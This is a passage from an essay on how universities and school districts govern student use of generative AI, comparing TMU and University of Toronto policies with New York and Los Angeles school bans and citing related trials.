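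For this essay, a mix seems better than any single rule. Students could research CBC at home with whatever tools they like, disclose them, and then write the argument in class from a page of notes. Some would bring notes written by a chatbot, but they would still have to understand them well enough to write for an hour. The plan works less well for a thesis or a long investigative article, where the teacher mostly wants to assess the rewriting.

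### The rules at Pringle's university

When Holyk interviewed TMU instructors in early 2023, the university's academic integrity policy, Policy 60, had no specific rule on AI, so they had to improvise. Miller said that handing in a chatbot's text without credit was technically plagiarism. At a session she ran for faculty, nearly half the participants said they were scared and worried about ChatGPT, and only a quarter said they were excited.

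Miller told Grady in March 2023 that professors had three approaches. They could design assessments to thwart the use of ChatGPT, let students use it to be more productive, or bring it into class to critique it, including its ethics and biases. For the first approach, she recommended replacing a general essay on Plato with one about a specific scholar's article, with citations from it. That was reasonable advice for the chatbots of the time, but it is much less effective now that a student can upload the article and ask for an essay with quotations. The other two approaches have held up better because neither relies on something the software can't do.

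The university then revised Policy 60. Students now need their instructor's explicit permission to use generative AI for coursework, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Learning and Teaching at TMU*, last updated in September 2024. Instructors can prohibit it, permit it for named tasks, or make it an essential part of the work. They don't have to use it, but those who do should teach students the basics of how it works and where it fails.

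According to the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT 101*, AI is an "unauthorized aid" if an instructor has explicitly restricted it. The difference from TMU's policy matters most when an instructor doesn't mention AI. A TMU student should then assume that AI isn't allowed, while the Toronto wording leaves a student less sure. The University of Toronto also declines to call unauthorized AI use plagiarism, on the grounds that language models don't stitch together other people's text. This matters because citing a source normally prevents plagiarism but doesn't make a forbidden aid acceptable. TMU now has a separate clause against submitting AI-made work without permission, so a student there can't avoid the rule by citing ChatGPT.

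When an instructor suspects misuse, TMU asks for a non-adversarial conversation in which the student shows how well she understands the work. The university doesn't endorse AI detectors. A conversation is fairer than relying on a detector's score, though it takes time, and a nervous student may explain her own essay badly.

TMU had also set up a leadership task force on generative AI by October 2025, according to Education News Canada's *New TMU task force launches to support responsible AI use* (2025), and the task force's report came out in 2026. Kheraj chairs it with Mark Robertson, the dean of libraries. Pringle isn't among the members listed in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Leadership Task Force*, so its recommendations should not be attributed to her. One of its working groups covers academic integrity, grading and tutoring. In his July interview, Kheraj said that a university-wide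 framework has to put academic freedom at its centre, because a computer science programme and a film programme will approach AI very differently.

That is a good reason to let instructors decide, but it makes the rules harder for students to follow. Someone taking five courses may face five sets of rules, some of which change from one assignment to the next. In November 2026, the university advised students to check the course outline first and ask if it was unclear. In the same advice, Dana Thomas, an associate dean of libraries, warns about "cognitive offloading", which means handing mental work to a tool. The libraries' workshops teach students to break a project into smaller tasks and ask where AI makes sense, if anywhere. This is close to teaching critical use, and it treats deciding not to use AI as a normal result.

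### Bans across whole school districts

In January 2023, New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, citing harm to learning and concerns about the safety and accuracy of its content. Schools could still request access to study the technology. The block didn't cover pupils' own phones or home computers, so it did little to stop them from using ChatGPT for homework. It most affected pupils who had no other way to get online.

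The city reversed course that May. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, wrote in *Chalkbeat* that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where understanding generative AI was crucial. These are roughly the arguments for teaching undergraduates with AI at TMU, but Banks was applying them to a school system that includes six-year-olds.

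In September 2026, New York and Los Angeles announced new bans on student use of generative AI, as *Education Week* reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, up to about age 14, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for students of every age.

New York's age limit is easier to defend than Los Angeles's moratorium. Young children are still learning to read and write, and a tool that does the exercise for them can take away the practice. New York's high schools still have about four years to teach students to use AI. The Los Angeles moratorium includes seventeen-year-olds who may be months away from a job or a university where AI is widely used, so schools there lose more of their chance to teach students to use it, and the loss grows the longer the moratorium lasts.

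The experiments only partly support each district's policy. Bastani and colleagues found that a plain chatbot harmed high school students, the group that New York left out of its ban and Los Angeles included. The Nigerian students who gained from supervised sessions were also in secondary school, and a ban on all student use would rule out a programme like theirs. Neither trial included young children, so the case for New York's age limit depends more on judgement about how children learn to read and write than on direct evidence about AI.
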